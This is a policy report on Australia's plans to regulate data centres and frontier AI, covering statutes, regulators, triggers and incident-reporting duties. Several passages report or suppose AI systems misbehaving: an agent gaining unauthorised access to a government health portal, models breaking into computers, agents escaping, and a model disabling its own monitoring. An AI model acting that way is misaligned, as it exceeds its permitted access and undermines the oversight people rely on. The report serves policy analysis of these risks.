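# AI governance in national standards with data-centre policy, or in a separate regime

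## What is being decided: the law, the regulator and the trigger

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) at two points, the data centre and the model. Data-centre policy is the set of rules and incentives for siting, powering, cooling and approving the facilities that house computing equipment. A model is the trained software that writes text, produces code or operates other programs. AI governance duties are legal obligations about how a company tests, secures and oversees a model, and about how the model behaves.

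Several governments are drafting data-centre rules and AI governance duties at the same time, and must decide whether to combine them. A joined regime puts both in a single law or policy instrument, while a separate regime gives the AI governance duties their own law, whatever happens to data-centre policy. Australia faced this choice in 2026, when it proposed national standards that grew out of its data-centre policy and then promised safety duties for frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose models.

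### What happens inside a data centre

A data centre holds racks of servers, storage and networking equipment. Servers do the computing, and those for AI contain specialised chips such as graphics processing units. According to *Energy demand from AI*, part of a 2025 study by the International Energy Agency, servers use about 60% of the electricity in a modern data centre on average. Cooling uses about 7% in an efficient large facility and over 30% in some less efficient ones.

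AI companies use data centres both to train models and to run them. BGO's *AI Training vs AI Inference*, a property investor's guide, describes training as feeding billions of text, image or video samples through a neural network and adjusting the network's parameters (its internal numbers) until it predicts accurately. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means computing a response when a user sends a question or a task. A company trains each version of a model roughly once but runs it every time anyone uses it. *The IEA Weighs in*, by the newsletter author currentclimatedp, quotes the International Energy Agency's 2026 finding that AI's energy use "has already shifted decisively from training to inference".

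Lawmakers need to distinguish training a model from running it because the two can happen in different countries. A trained model is a very large file of numbers, so a company could train one in Texas, copy it to servers in Ireland and sell access to customers in Sydney. Australia would then have users of the model but no data centre involved in training or running it. A country may also host the training of a model that its residents never use.

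Data centres draw government attention mainly because of power, water and neighbours. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from 2026, puts their electricity use at 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 and projects about 950 in 2030, around 3% of world demand. Use by AI-focused centres grew 50% in 2025. By 2027, a single rack the size of a large refrigerator could have the peak demand of 65 households. In *Speech to AFR AI Summit*, Australia's assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, said legislators in at least eleven American states had introduced bills in 2026 to pause or ban new construction, and that local opposition had blocked an estimated $18 billion of projects. He also said he was dwelling on data centres "not because AI policy reduces to data centres".

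Governments worry about AI models for different reasons than they worry about data centres. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) traced the unease about models to a string of hacking incidents involving companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, including an OpenAI model's breach of an Australian government website. Rules on water and grid connections do not cover such incidents, since a company could pay its connection costs in full and still release a model that breaks into other people's computers.

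Voters may not separate AI governance from data-centre policy. The IEA calls data centres a highly visible flashpoint for concern about energy prices and the environment, and notes that surveys also find growing concern about AI's effects on jobs and society. Construction sites are the one part of the AI industry that people can protest against in person. This is probably part of the appeal of a single package, but it is not evidence that the package would work.

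### Three things called a standard

The phrase "national standards for AI" causes trouble in this debate, because people use the word "standard" for three different things.

A voluntary technical standard is a published document of specifications and procedures that a company may ignore without breaking the law. The usual example for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023. It describes a management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to keep track of its own AI. In a 2024 note, the Australian technology industry group TCA called it the leading international standard of that type and listed it among the sources for a voluntary AI safety standard in Australia. Falsely claiming to comply with a voluntary standard can raise concerns under the consumer law's provisions on misleading conduct, according to the Department of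 Industry, Science and Resources' *Do all products have to meet Australian standards*.

A mandatory technical standard is often a voluntary standard that a law has made compulsory by referring to it. Safe Work Australia, the workplace safety agency, states in its *Model WHS Laws* guidance that "Standards are not laws", and conformity is compulsory only where a law requires it. The catalogue of Standards Australia, the national standards body, holds about 7,519 documents, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources counts a third of them as referred to in federal, state or territory regulation. Such a reference does not always make a standard mandatory, although the Department of Finance's *Best practice handbook on standards and conformance policy* (2026) equates "standards referenced in regulation" with mandatory standards. The National Construction Code, for example, refers to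 many standards as one accepted way of showing compliance, and builders may use another method if it also shows compliance.

The third thing called a "standard" is a rule in legislation. The Australian Standards for AI, which the government announced in July 2026 and plans to legislate in early 2027, are of this kind. *AI in Australia's interests*, the announcement by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, promised among other things a legal obligation on large data centres to underwrite their own new power supply. This is an ordinary statutory obligation, which a parliament could as easily call a requirement or a condition. The Australian Standards for AI are not a compulsory version of ISO/IEC 42001.

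A law can combine legal obligations with technical standards. An act might require frontier AI companies to run a risk-management system and accept ISO/IEC 42001 as one proof that they do, much as the construction code treats building standards. The obligation would still come from the act, and the standard would only help a company show that it had complied.

### "Together or separate" is three choices

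The question of whether data-centre rules and AI governance duties belong together involves three decisions, and a government can answer each one differently.

- **Statute.** Do both sets of rules sit in the same act?
- **Regulator.** Does the same body receive the reports, inspect the companies and seek the penalties?
- **Trigger.** Does the same fact bring someone under both sets of rules? That fact might be running a building of a given size, training a model in the country, or offering a model there.

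Two rules can be in the same law but have different regulators and triggers. Suppose a country passes a Computing and AI Act. Part A applies to anyone who operates a data centre with a grid connection above 50 megawatts. It requires them to pay for the connection, and the energy regulator enforces it. Part B applies to any company that offers a frontier model to customers in the country, wherever they trained it. It requires the company to report serious incidents to an AI safety commissioner.

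A foreign developer with local customers but no local building falls under Part B only. A landlord that rents a very large data centre to banks falls under Part A only. A developer that owns a large local site and sells its model locally answers to both regulators, on different matters.

Suppose parliament amended one clause so that Part B applied only to anyone who trains a frontier model in a data centre covered by Part A. The act's title and the commissioner's powers would stay the same, but the law would no longer cover the foreign developer, even if it had a million customers in the country. If parliament instead kept the original Part B and moved it, word for word, into a separate act, nobody's obligations would change.

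The trigger has the most effect on whom a regime covers, and the statute has the least, though it gets most of the attention. The regulator falls somewhere in between. It does not change who owes the duty, but it affects whether anyone competent and willing is there to enforce it. The statute still matters indirectly. Two sets of rules in one bill pass or stall together, and a drafter who has already defined "large data centre" for the power rules will be tempted to reuse that definition for the safety rules.

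Proposals can leave these choices partly unresolved. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Getting it right* (2026), Australia's September consultation paper, has one set of requirements for large data centres and another set of conditions for AI training, which suggests two triggers in one instrument. The law firm Clayton Utz's *Nine governments, one rulebook* found it unclear what the conditions "associated with delivering AI training" referred to. In November, Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reported a plan for a regulator to oversee all frontier AI companies "operating in Australia". "Operating" could mean training a model there, running one there or only selling access, and the choice of meaning could determine whether the regulator covers the Texan developer with customers in Sydney.

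### Five elements of an enforceable duty

Whichever way a government makes the three choices, the duties it creates are enforceable when the law specifies who must act, which event or act the duty covers, the deadline, the receiving authority, and the penalty. If any of these is missing, a company may be able to avoid the duty. Without a deadline, for instance, it could delay a report indefinitely without breaking the law.

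California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) contains a binding reporting duty on which to test this. The legal site CounselStack reproduces the clause. The G7 group of large democracies addresses the same subject in its voluntary code of conduct, which urges AI developers to "Work towards responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents", as quoted in TechRepublic's *G7 Countries Establish Voluntary AI Code of Conduct*.

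| Element | SB 53 | G7 code |
|---|---|---|
| Who | A frontier developer | Organisations developing advanced AI systems |
| Event | A critical safety incident involving one of its frontier models | "Incidents" |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | None |
| Authority | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an authority with jurisdiction, such as a law enforcement agency | Industry, governments, civil society and academia |
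| Penalty | A civil penalty, which the Attorney General enforces | None |

The reporting clause in SB 53 relies on other parts of the act for its penalty and definitions, as the California Legislature's digest of the bill shows. The act defines frontier models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. A reader who wants to know whether a duty is enforceable therefore has to read the whole law, not only the clause that imposes the duty.

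The G7 sentence lacks a deadline and a penalty, and the phrase "work towards" also requires very little. A company that has held one meeting about incident reporting can truthfully claim to be working towards it. The official text, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, likewise uses "should" and "are encouraged to" where a statute would use "must", because the governments wanted a voluntary code.

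A promise to create a duty is harder to classify. One recommendation that Australia accepted in November 2026, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is for the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". This asks the government only to consider a duty, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) observed that the recommendations set no reporting rule or start date. The prime minister's announcement the same day, as Xinhua reported it, went further and touched on all five elements: frontier AI companies would have to notify the government of incidents "rapidly" or face significant penalties. But it lacked the detail a company would need to work out whether a report was due by a given day.

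A duty can also have all five elements and still go unenforced, because the authority has no staff or the Attorney General has other priorities. The elements make enforcement possible, but evidence that it happens has to come from the operating record.

### Why incident reporting is the test

An incident reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell a named authority about a defined event within a set time. Regimes contain many other duties, some of which matter more for safety, but reporting is useful for comparing regimes because it is unusually easy to tell whether a company has complied.

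Two of the obligations that Australia has announced are that large data centres be "as water efficient as possible", in the words of Albanese and colleagues, and that frontier AI companies maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment. A dispute over either one is about degree, and each side will bring experts, whereas a dispute over a missed report is mostly about whether the event happened, when the company found out and when the authority heard of it.

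Failure to report an incident also tends to come to light, because incidents usually leave evidence that the company does not control. The victim has server logs, employees talk, and another firm may notice the same intrusion. Once the incident surfaces, the authority can see that the company did not report it. A company that skimps on internal testing, by contrast, may never face the consequences if nothing goes wrong. In the OpenAI case, for example, the unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal happened in June, and the government heard about it only in September. That delay alone does not show whether OpenAI would have broken a rule like California's, because the 15-day deadline runs from discovery and would depend on when OpenAI discovered the access.

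Incident reports can also be counted. California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an annual account of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, starting on 1 January 2027, according to *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of required reports. The legislature exempted the individual reports from the state's public records law, which limits what outsiders can learn.

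The test measures only the AI governance half of a regime, so a law that also covers data centres could protect household power bills very well and still fail. It also gives credit for reporting problems, which is different from preventing them. If the reporting deadline runs from discovery, a company has some reason not to look too hard for problems, unless the same law also requires it to monitor its models.

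## Case history: Australia's AI standards, 2024 to 2026

Between September 2024 and November 2026, the Australian government proposed duties for high-risk AI, dropped them, turned to data centres, and then added duties for frontier AI companies to its data-centre package. By 5 December 2026, none of these steps had brought a new AI governance duty into force. General laws on privacy, consumer protection and crime applied to AI throughout.

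| Date | Step | Main target | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Ten mandatory guardrails | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI | Proposal, later dropped |
| December 2025 | National AI Plan | The whole economy | Policy; existing laws continue |
| Early 2026 | Data Centre Expectations | Data-centre companies | Non-binding |
| July 2026 | Australian Standards for AI | Large data centres and AI training | Announcement; legislation to follow |
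| September 2026 | Consultation paper on the standards | Large data centres and AI training | Consultation |
| 10 November 2026 | Six obligations and a regulator | Frontier AI companies | Announcement; legislation to follow |
| 24 November 2026 | Final report of a parliamentary committee | Government | Recommendations |

### Ten guardrails for high-risk AI

In September 2024 the government published two documents with similar contents. The National Artificial Intelligence Centre's *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) gave all Australian organisations practical guidance on using AI safely. The Australian Government's *Proposals paper for introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high risk settings* contained ten requirements that would become compulsory for high-risk AI. Both came out of a consultation that began in 2023 and were meant to control risky uses while leaving low-risk ones largely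 alone.

The 2024 proposals paper defined high-risk AI in two ways. The first depended on a system's intended and foreseeable uses, so software that ranks job applicants might qualify but a spam filter would not. The second covered general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use for many different tasks. Frontier models are general-purpose, so the proposal already covered them.

A notice from the Australian Government explained that the guardrails would apply to developers, who build AI systems, and to deployers, who put them to use. The law firm's summary in Clayton Utz's *Australian Government proposes package of AI reforms* goes through them one by one. In shortened form, an organisation would have to:

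1. set up and publish an accountability process;
2. run a risk-management process;
3. protect its AI systems and govern the data they use;
4. test models, and monitor them once they are in use;
5. keep a human able to control the system and intervene;
6. tell people when AI makes decisions about them, talks to them or generates what they see;
7. give affected people a way to challenge the outcome;
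8. share information with other organisations in the AI supply chain;
9. keep records that let third parties check compliance;
10. carry out conformity assessments, which are formal checks against the guardrails.

The voluntary standard differed mainly in its tenth item, where it had organisations engage with their stakeholders instead.

The eighth guardrail was the closest the 2024 list came to an incident reporting duty. It included sharing data about "adverse incidents and significant model failures" with other organisations in the supply chain. For example, a company that built a hospital triage tool on another developer's model and found that the tool missed strokes would have to share what it knew with the hospital and the model's developer. The guardrail did not itself require a report to a government authority or set a deadline for reporting, so it lacked two of the five elements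 of an enforceable reporting duty.

The government also left open which law would contain the guardrails. The law firm JWS (2024) summarised three options. Parliament could write the guardrails into existing sector laws as needed, pass a framework law that adapted those laws together, or pass a new AI act for the whole economy. A new act would have been a separate regime in this report's sense. The first option would have scattered the duties among laws on medicine, finance and so on, probably with the existing regulators enforcing them. None of the options involved data-centre policy, so the choice in 2024 was whether to combine AI rules with sector laws or keep them separate.

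### Back to existing law

In its National AI Plan of December 2025, the government abandoned the mandatory guardrails and relied on existing laws. It kept that position in its April 2026 reply to a Senate inquiry. *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026) describes established laws as the foundation for handling AI risks and likens AI to electricity and the internet, as a general-purpose technology that can reshape productivity, business and public services. The comparison fits the policy fairly well, because the uses of electricity also fall under several laws, including consumer law for faulty appliances and workplace law for unsafe wiring.

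This approach leaves a gap in incident reporting. Existing duties apply to particular types of harm or business, and may not cover a developer whose model causes problems elsewhere. Operators of critical infrastructure, for example, already had to report serious cyber incidents affecting their own assets, but those rules did not require the developer of an AI system that broke in to report the incident.

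Meanwhile, existing law was changing. Mills (2026) noted in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* that some rules under a 2024 privacy act take effect on 10 December 2026. These rules are separate from the Australian Standards for AI and will bind companies before any part of the standards does.

The government also set up an AI Safety Institute, a public body to test and study AI models. When ministers announced the standards in July 2026, the institute was new and there were no safety duties for it to check. Its role became more important in November.

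### From expectations to standards

In early 2026 the government published its Data Centre Expectations, which set out what it wanted from companies building and running data centres. The expectations were not legally binding, though a company that fell short might lose the government's goodwill.

In July 2026, Albanese and colleagues announced that the government would build on the expectations and legislate. Large data centres would have to underwrite their own new power supply, pay their full share of connection costs, reduce their power use when the grid needed it, and be as water efficient as possible. Underwriting supply roughly means taking on the financial risk of new generation, for instance through a long contract to buy a wind farm's output, so that the data centre does not simply compete with households for existing power. The federal government would also work with the states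 and territories on where large data centres should go, with input from local communities.

The ministers described all this as a framework for "large data centres and AI training", but nearly all the specific obligations concerned the data centres. Their firmest commitment on training was about copyright. They said Australian artists should have control over any use of their work in AI training. The standards would also streamline compliance checks for requirements including energy, water and safety, but the ministers did not specify the safety requirements.

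The government promised to outline its priorities for AI consumer safety in a second announcement "in coming weeks", building on the AI Safety Institute. By September these priorities included a digital duty of care (an obligation on online services to guard against foreseeable harm to users), improved privacy safeguards and consumer protections. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet described the standards as complementing these priorities, which implies two tracks. Australia's July plan therefore covered data centres and AI training in one instrument and handled protection for people who use AI products separately.

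In July the government also established the Office of AI, on the day of the announcement, inside the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Its task was to speed up implementation of the standards across the country. It was a coordinating body, and ministers gave it no authority to fine anyone. They also named no regulator for the power and water obligations.

National Cabinet, where the prime minister meets the leaders of the six states and two territories, was due to consider the approach in August. It matters to the data-centre half of the package because states and territories control much of the planning system. However, it cannot make law, so an agreement there could commit governments politically but not bind companies.

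### The September consultation paper

The consultation paper turned the July announcement into two lists. The first contains requirements for large data centres, under five heads:

- contributing to Australia's energy transition;
- minimising water use through efficient and sustainable solutions;
- imposing no net costs on consumers and communities;
- engaging with local communities and councils;
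- helping to build skills and training opportunities.

Some of these are broader than the July versions. Paying for a grid connection is a fairly definite obligation. To show that it imposes "no net costs" on a community, a company would first have to agree with the regulator on which costs and benefits to count, and over how many years.

The second list, "Conditions for AI training", covers security and safety, investment in local capability and research, and support for creative workers. According to the heading on security and safety, both "will benefit from AI training" in Australia. The department makes a similar case for hosting AI in its introduction, arguing that Australia must not forgo data-centre investment, which it considers essential to national security, productivity and resilience, and that the country could become an infrastructure partner for its region.

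Because the two lists have different triggers, a developer that rents computing power in someone else's building might be subject to only the second list, or its landlord might have to pass the conditions on through the lease. Either way, training conditions do not apply to a company that trains its models abroad and only sells access to Australians.

Australian governments already share the regulation and approval of data centres, and the paper says the standards would "complement, not duplicate" state and territory planning processes. A developer would therefore still need planning permission from the state, and would also have to meet the national requirements. Governments can enforce the data-centre rules at this stage because a company needs their approval before it can build. They could have some of the same leverage over AI training if a company needed permission to train, and the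 department promised faster approvals and simpler compliance along with the training conditions.

None of this was binding in September. The department was seeking submissions on a proposed set of requirements, and legislation was still expected in early 2027.

### Parliament's advice in October

The argument changed soon after the consultation began. In September, OpenAI told the government that one of its agents, a model that carries out tasks by itself on a computer, had gained unauthorised access to a Medicare data portal in June. In October, the bipartisan committee that parliament had set up in August to examine AI wrote to the prime minister with early advice.

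According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), the committee wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. An ordinary reporting duty relies on the company to disclose its own failures, whereas an embedded expert could report them without waiting for management to decide. The expert would still need enough access to notice an incident. The committee made the proposal in a letter, and it could advise but not legislate.

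The committee also proposed that companies wanting to train models in Australia should have to give security agencies early access to new ones. This safety measure has the same trigger as the conditions in the consultation paper. A company might accept it in order to build a large training site near cheap solar power, but one with no plans to train in Australia would have no such incentive, and the government would see its new models when everyone else did.

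Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the inquiry that the company would support a mandatory reporting framework for similar incidents. That support probably made the next step politically easier, but it left the harder details unsettled, since a company can support mandatory reporting in general and still object to a 24-hour deadline or a wide definition of "incident".

### Six obligations for frontier AI companies

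On 10 November 2026 Albanese announced that the standards would include mandatory safety and security protections. Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting* places them within the planned Australian AI Standards legislation. Frontier AI companies would have to:

1. maintain security controls across all stages of development and deployment;
2. identify and manage serious risks associated with their models;
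3. rapidly notify the Australian government of incidents;
4. allow independent evaluation of their models;
5. maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
6. respond to updated standards and rules as technologies change.

Several of these bring back parts of the 2024 guardrails, including risk management, security and a published account of how the company governs itself. Independent evaluation covers some of what conformity assessment would have covered. The notification duty extends furthest beyond the old list, because the report goes to the government as well as to business partners.

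The new list also applies only to frontier AI companies, whereas the 2024 version covered anyone who developed or deployed a high-risk system. A recruitment firm that buys an AI tool to rank applicants would have had duties under the guardrails but has none under the six obligations. The list has no equivalent of the guardrails on telling people about AI decisions and letting them challenge the outcome. Anyone harmed by an ordinary company's use of AI would have to rely on existing law or on any measures that follow from the consumer safety priorities.

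The sixth obligation could matter a good deal. If the act lets the government update the rules later, parliament might pass the main duties in 2027 and leave reporting deadlines or technical thresholds to instruments that officials can revise more quickly. This would suit a technology that changes every few months, but companies might not find their reporting deadlines in the act itself.

The announcements are not law, though they are easy to mistake for it. The headline on Mills's article describes Australia as legislating six obligations, but the text puts the legislation in early 2027. Reports on the day also differed on how firm the plan was. The Guardian, as relayed by Bot Mutiny, reported that the government was considering the six obligations, while Xinhua reported that the standards "will require" them. The government had not published a bill, which would settle the matter.

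### A regulator, an evaluator and an office

The government plans a new AI safety regulator to enforce the obligations. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the regulator could seek significant penalties from companies that breach their security and safety obligations, refuse independent checks, or fail to report cybersecurity incidents to the government quickly.

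Officials gave the evaluations to the AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, rather than to the regulator. The Office of AI, in the prime minister's department, is the third body involved. If the institute found during an evaluation that a model could break into other computers, it would have to pass the finding to the regulator, which would decide whether the company had failed to manage a serious risk. Companies may be more candid with the testers because the testers would not decide on punishment. However, the handover could fail if the law does not let the two bodies share confidential information.

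Staffing is a more immediate problem. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, called for clear capability requirements for the people who test high-risk models and investigate serious incidents. Its chief executive, Prins Ralston, asked, "Where are those people in the plan?" The government's own reviewers recommended that the institute consider what capacity it needs for technical research and evaluation. The government had therefore chosen the institute as its evaluator before knowing how many staff the work would require.

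### Eighteen recommendations, and the word "consider"

On the same day, the government released the 18 recommendations of a rapid review it had commissioned in September, after OpenAI's notice. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) ran the review with the AI Safety Institute, the Office of AI, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's signals intelligence and cyber-security agency) and Services Australia, which administers the portal.

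PM&C's *Terms of Reference* gives the formal title as a rapid review into "Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident". That scope helps explain why many of the recommendations concern the government's own defences. According to EconoTimes, the reviewers proposed AI training for agency staff, stronger baseline security and fewer government systems reachable from the internet. They also wanted ministers to court frontier AI companies to do more of their research, model training and safety work in Australia. The review, which followed a breach, therefore also supported the investment case for the standards.

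Recommendation 3 is for the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The reporting would cover matters "including but not limited to misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". Misaligned behaviour means a model acting against what its developers or users intended, and an agentic cyber incident is a break-in or similar event that an AI agent carries out.

The category of misaligned behaviour is wide. It would include a model's attempt to disable its own monitoring during an internal test, even though nobody outside the company would have been harmed. A duty limited to cybersecurity incidents might not cover such an attempt. The phrase "time-bound" also avoids one of the weaknesses of "rapidly", because it implies a specific deadline.

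The reviewers recommended only that a notification requirement be considered, so the prime minister's promise to impose one is the better guide to what the government intends to do. The recommendation has more detail on what a report might cover. Albanese suggested that the full review was withheld for national security reasons. Without it, outsiders cannot tell why the reviewers wrote only "consider" or whether they had a specific notification deadline in mind. By contrast, the recommendation on national crisis plans requires the responsible agencies to report by the end of 2026 on how AI could affect the hazards those plans cover.

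Recommendation 4 aims to make companies more willing to report. The government would explore support for timely reports of incidents and near misses, for example through protections "analogous to existing Limited Use protections". In Australian cyber-security law, these existing protections restrict how agencies may use information that a company gives them about an incident, so that the company can ask for help without giving a regulator evidence for a penalty. Including near misses is sensible because a failed intrusion can reveal the same flaw in a model as a successful one.

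Under Recommendation 8, by contrast, the Attorney-General's Department would consider options for changing the criminal law, in consultation with the federal police, the Department of Home Affairs and other agencies. One option is criminal penalties for egregious breaches of regulation. Another is a standalone "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply to the developer of a model that behaves harmfully if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm".

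The proposed offence would avoid the awkward question in criminal law of whose intention counts when software does the harmful act. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company wanted the model to break into a system. The court would instead consider whether the company had taken reasonable steps, such as isolating an experimental model from the internet or monitoring what it did there. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

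Such an offence punishes poor prevention, so a company could report an incident within the hour and still face prosecution for letting it happen. This gives its lawyers a reason to delay the report while they work out how much the company would be admitting. The protections in recommendation 4 could reduce that problem if they also apply to criminal proceedings. Parliament would need to settle the offence and the protections together. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argues that criminal liability should extend to the people in charge of AI companies, because the companies are so wealthy that "it's almost impossible to fine them enough".

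### One law, a dedicated regulator and a moving trigger

On the first of the three choices, the statute, the plan combines AI governance with data-centre policy. The Australian Standards for AI, which the government expects to legislate, include the power and water obligations, the conditions for AI training and the six safety obligations. Drafters could still divide the package into several bills, but ministers have presented it as one scheme.

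The AI safety regulator would be at least partly separate from data-centre oversight. It would be a specialist body for frontier AI companies, and the November plan does not give it the task of checking power contracts or cooling systems. State and territory planning authorities would continue to approve data centres. Australia's plan thus looks more like the previous section's hypothetical Computing and AI Act, which has one title but different enforcers, than a plan for a single agency to enforce everything.

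The trigger for safety duties has changed most. In 2024 it was developing or deploying high-risk AI. The September paper and the committee's October letter tied conditions to training AI in Australia. In November the government changed the trigger to operating in the country, and The Straits Times likewise reported that the safeguards would apply to companies "when operating in Australia". The Texan developer with customers in Sydney would have no obligations under a training trigger, but would have all six under an operating trigger if selling access counts as operating.

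The earlier trigger still has support. The committee, formally the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, delivered its final report on 24 November. According to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*, the report supports national standards for the effects of data centres on energy and water, computing capacity reserved for domestic use, and conditions on companies that train advanced models in Australia. If the government accepts this advice, the law could have three triggers: running a large data centre, training a model in Australia and operating there. A company that did all three would have three sets of duties, which need not be a problem as long as the drafters keep the definitions distinct.

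Reports of the November plan also differ slightly on what triggers the duties. In EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026), they apply to companies "seeking to operate" in the country, which could mean that a company must satisfy the regulator before it enters the market. In Telecompaper's report, they apply to companies "developing and operating" frontier models, which, read strictly, might exclude a firm that runs a frontier model developed by someone else. News reports are a poor guide to legal wording, but the drafters will have to choose between these readings.

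### What remains undefined

The reporting duty still lacks most of what a company would need in order to comply with it.

**Who must report.** The government defines frontier AI companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models. It has not set a threshold, such as an amount of training compute, that would let a company work out whether it qualifies. It is also unclear whether the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, counts as operating in Australia when an Australian business runs a copy on its own servers. A Chinese developer, for example, may have no staff, customers or computers in the country.

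Definitions of a reportable incident vary. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* describes reports of incidents involving the companies' systems, while Information Age refers to cybersecurity incidents. Recommendation 3 also covers misaligned behaviour, and recommendation 4 adds near misses. A company could have no reportable events in a year under the narrowest definition and hundreds under the widest.

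The duty to report incidents "rapidly" sets no time limit. OpenAI learned of the June incident in August and told the government in September, which few people would call rapid. Most cases will be harder to judge. A company that takes four days to confirm what its model did, and reports on the fifth, cannot tell from the word "rapidly" whether it has complied. The duty also needs a starting point, which could be when the incident happened, when the company discovered it, or when the company had reason to suspect it.

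The notice is to go to the Australian government, and the new regulator would enforce the duty. The government has not yet decided whether the reports would go to the regulator, the cyber-security agency or a shared portal. Where they go matters because OpenAI's notice went to a public mailbox and took five days to reach the government's cyber-security centre.

Mills noted that the government had yet to specify the civil penalties. A "significant" penalty could be large enough to matter to a frontier AI company, or small enough for it to treat as a routine business expense. The criminal options in recommendation 8 remain undecided. When a journalist asked whether the June incident would have breached the proposed laws, Albanese did not answer directly.

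The start date is also undecided. In July the government expected the standards to be law early in 2027. By November it planned to introduce its AI legislation in parliament in 2027, according to Reuters as quoted by Bot Mutiny. EconoTimes noted that it had set no date. Both houses must then pass the bill, and companies often get time to prepare before their duties begin.

The latest step is the committee's final report, which makes more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business's *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reported that the committee backs an AI safety regulator, which the prime minister had already announced, and wants a permanent parliamentary committee to monitor AI. The committee also recommends a mechanism for paying creators whose work trains AI models, with penalties for companies that do not comply. The government now has the recommendations but is not obliged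 to adopt them.

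## The arguments for joining and for separating

Arguments for joining or separating data-centre policy and AI governance duties usually address only one of the three choices, which are whether the two should share a statute, a regulator or a trigger. For instance, a good reason to attach conditions to a building approval may be irrelevant to whether a frontier developer's reporting duty belongs in the same act as a water-efficiency rule. Advocates on both sides tend to overlook this, so they often claim more than their arguments support.

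### Bargaining over a site

Australian officials argue for tying AI governance duties to training sites roughly as follows:

1. A company that wants to train a frontier model in Australia needs approvals, power and legal certainty about copyright.
2. The government can attach conditions to what it grants.
3. A company with nothing to gain from the government has little reason to cooperate with it.
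4. Australia should therefore attract AI training and make cooperation on safety a condition.

Officials from several agencies made versions of this argument at a parliamentary hearing in September, according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (2026). Cameron Gifford, a deputy secretary in the prime minister's department, said the government wanted "access and influence" with companies that train models in the country. Abigail Bradshaw, who heads the Australian Signals Directorate, suggested that the government could force companies to give it early access to new models so it could test them and propose safety improvements. Jenna Priestley of the Attorney-General's Department applied the same reasoning to payments for creative work.

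Good Ancestors, an Australian policy organisation, had already turned the idea into a scheme. *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* (2026), by its chief executive, describes the scheme in The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). A company training AI in Australia would need a permit. It would pay a fee into general revenue, let Australian rights holders opt out, meet the Data Centre Expectations and accept other conditions in the national interest. In return, copyright would not restrict its training, and the government would help it get power sooner.

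The permit would not let companies bypass paywalls, so publishers could still sell access to the material behind them. A separate public fund, modelled on the scheme that pays authors for library lending, would support creators. The chief executive compares training a model to a fuel refinery and running one to a petrol station. Both have value, but only the refinery gives its host country a critical place in the supply chain.

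Companies have other options, as the chief executive concedes. They could stay in the United States, where early court rulings have favoured AI training, or go to Canada or Japan. Australia can therefore ask only for what a company would accept rather than build elsewhere. A 24-hour reporting duty that binds only companies training in Australia gives them a reason to train elsewhere. Moving a site to Japan would not avoid the duty if it bound every company that sells frontier models to Australians.

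A permit may also be hard to revise. Good Ancestors says its proposal would give companies legal certainty and the government "ongoing levers to adjust the permit". A company about to spend billions of dollars on a site will want the certainty and resist later changes. Reporting deadlines and definitions of an incident will probably need to change as models change, which is awkward if they are part of a deal to build a data centre.

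Some of what the officials wanted does not require local training. Bradshaw said her agency was "learning largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations" about AI agents that escape or behave abnormally. A reporting duty on every frontier AI company operating in Australia would address this, wherever the companies train their models. Chris Crozier, the Department of Defence's chief AI and information officer, worried about technology hosted offshore, where "someone can have a bad day and turn it off". Keeping a copy of a foreign-trained model on Australian servers would remove much of that risk, if the developer agreed to supply one.

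Anna-Maria Arabia, chief executive of the new Australian Council on AI Strategy, goes further than the officials and says the planned regulator will be effective only if Australia joins the frontier AI supply chain (So, 2026, *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements*). She therefore wants to "attract training compute to Australia", and sees copyright licensing as the first and main barrier.

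Arabia has a point about practical influence, because a regulator can more easily question engineers who work nearby, and a company with a large local site has assets that a court can reach. Helen Wilson of the industry department also told the September hearing that local training would help bring Australian specialists home from Silicon Valley, which would ease the staffing problem at the AI Safety Institute.

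But "only if" is too strong. A regulator with the right legal powers can fine a company that has Australian revenue, or stop government agencies from buying its products. The companies hardest to reach are those with no Australian staff, customers or revenue, such as a foreign developer that releases its model for anyone to download. Such a company is also unlikely to build a training site in Australia, so Arabia's remedy would not help much where a regulator is weakest.

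### Finding and measuring computing power

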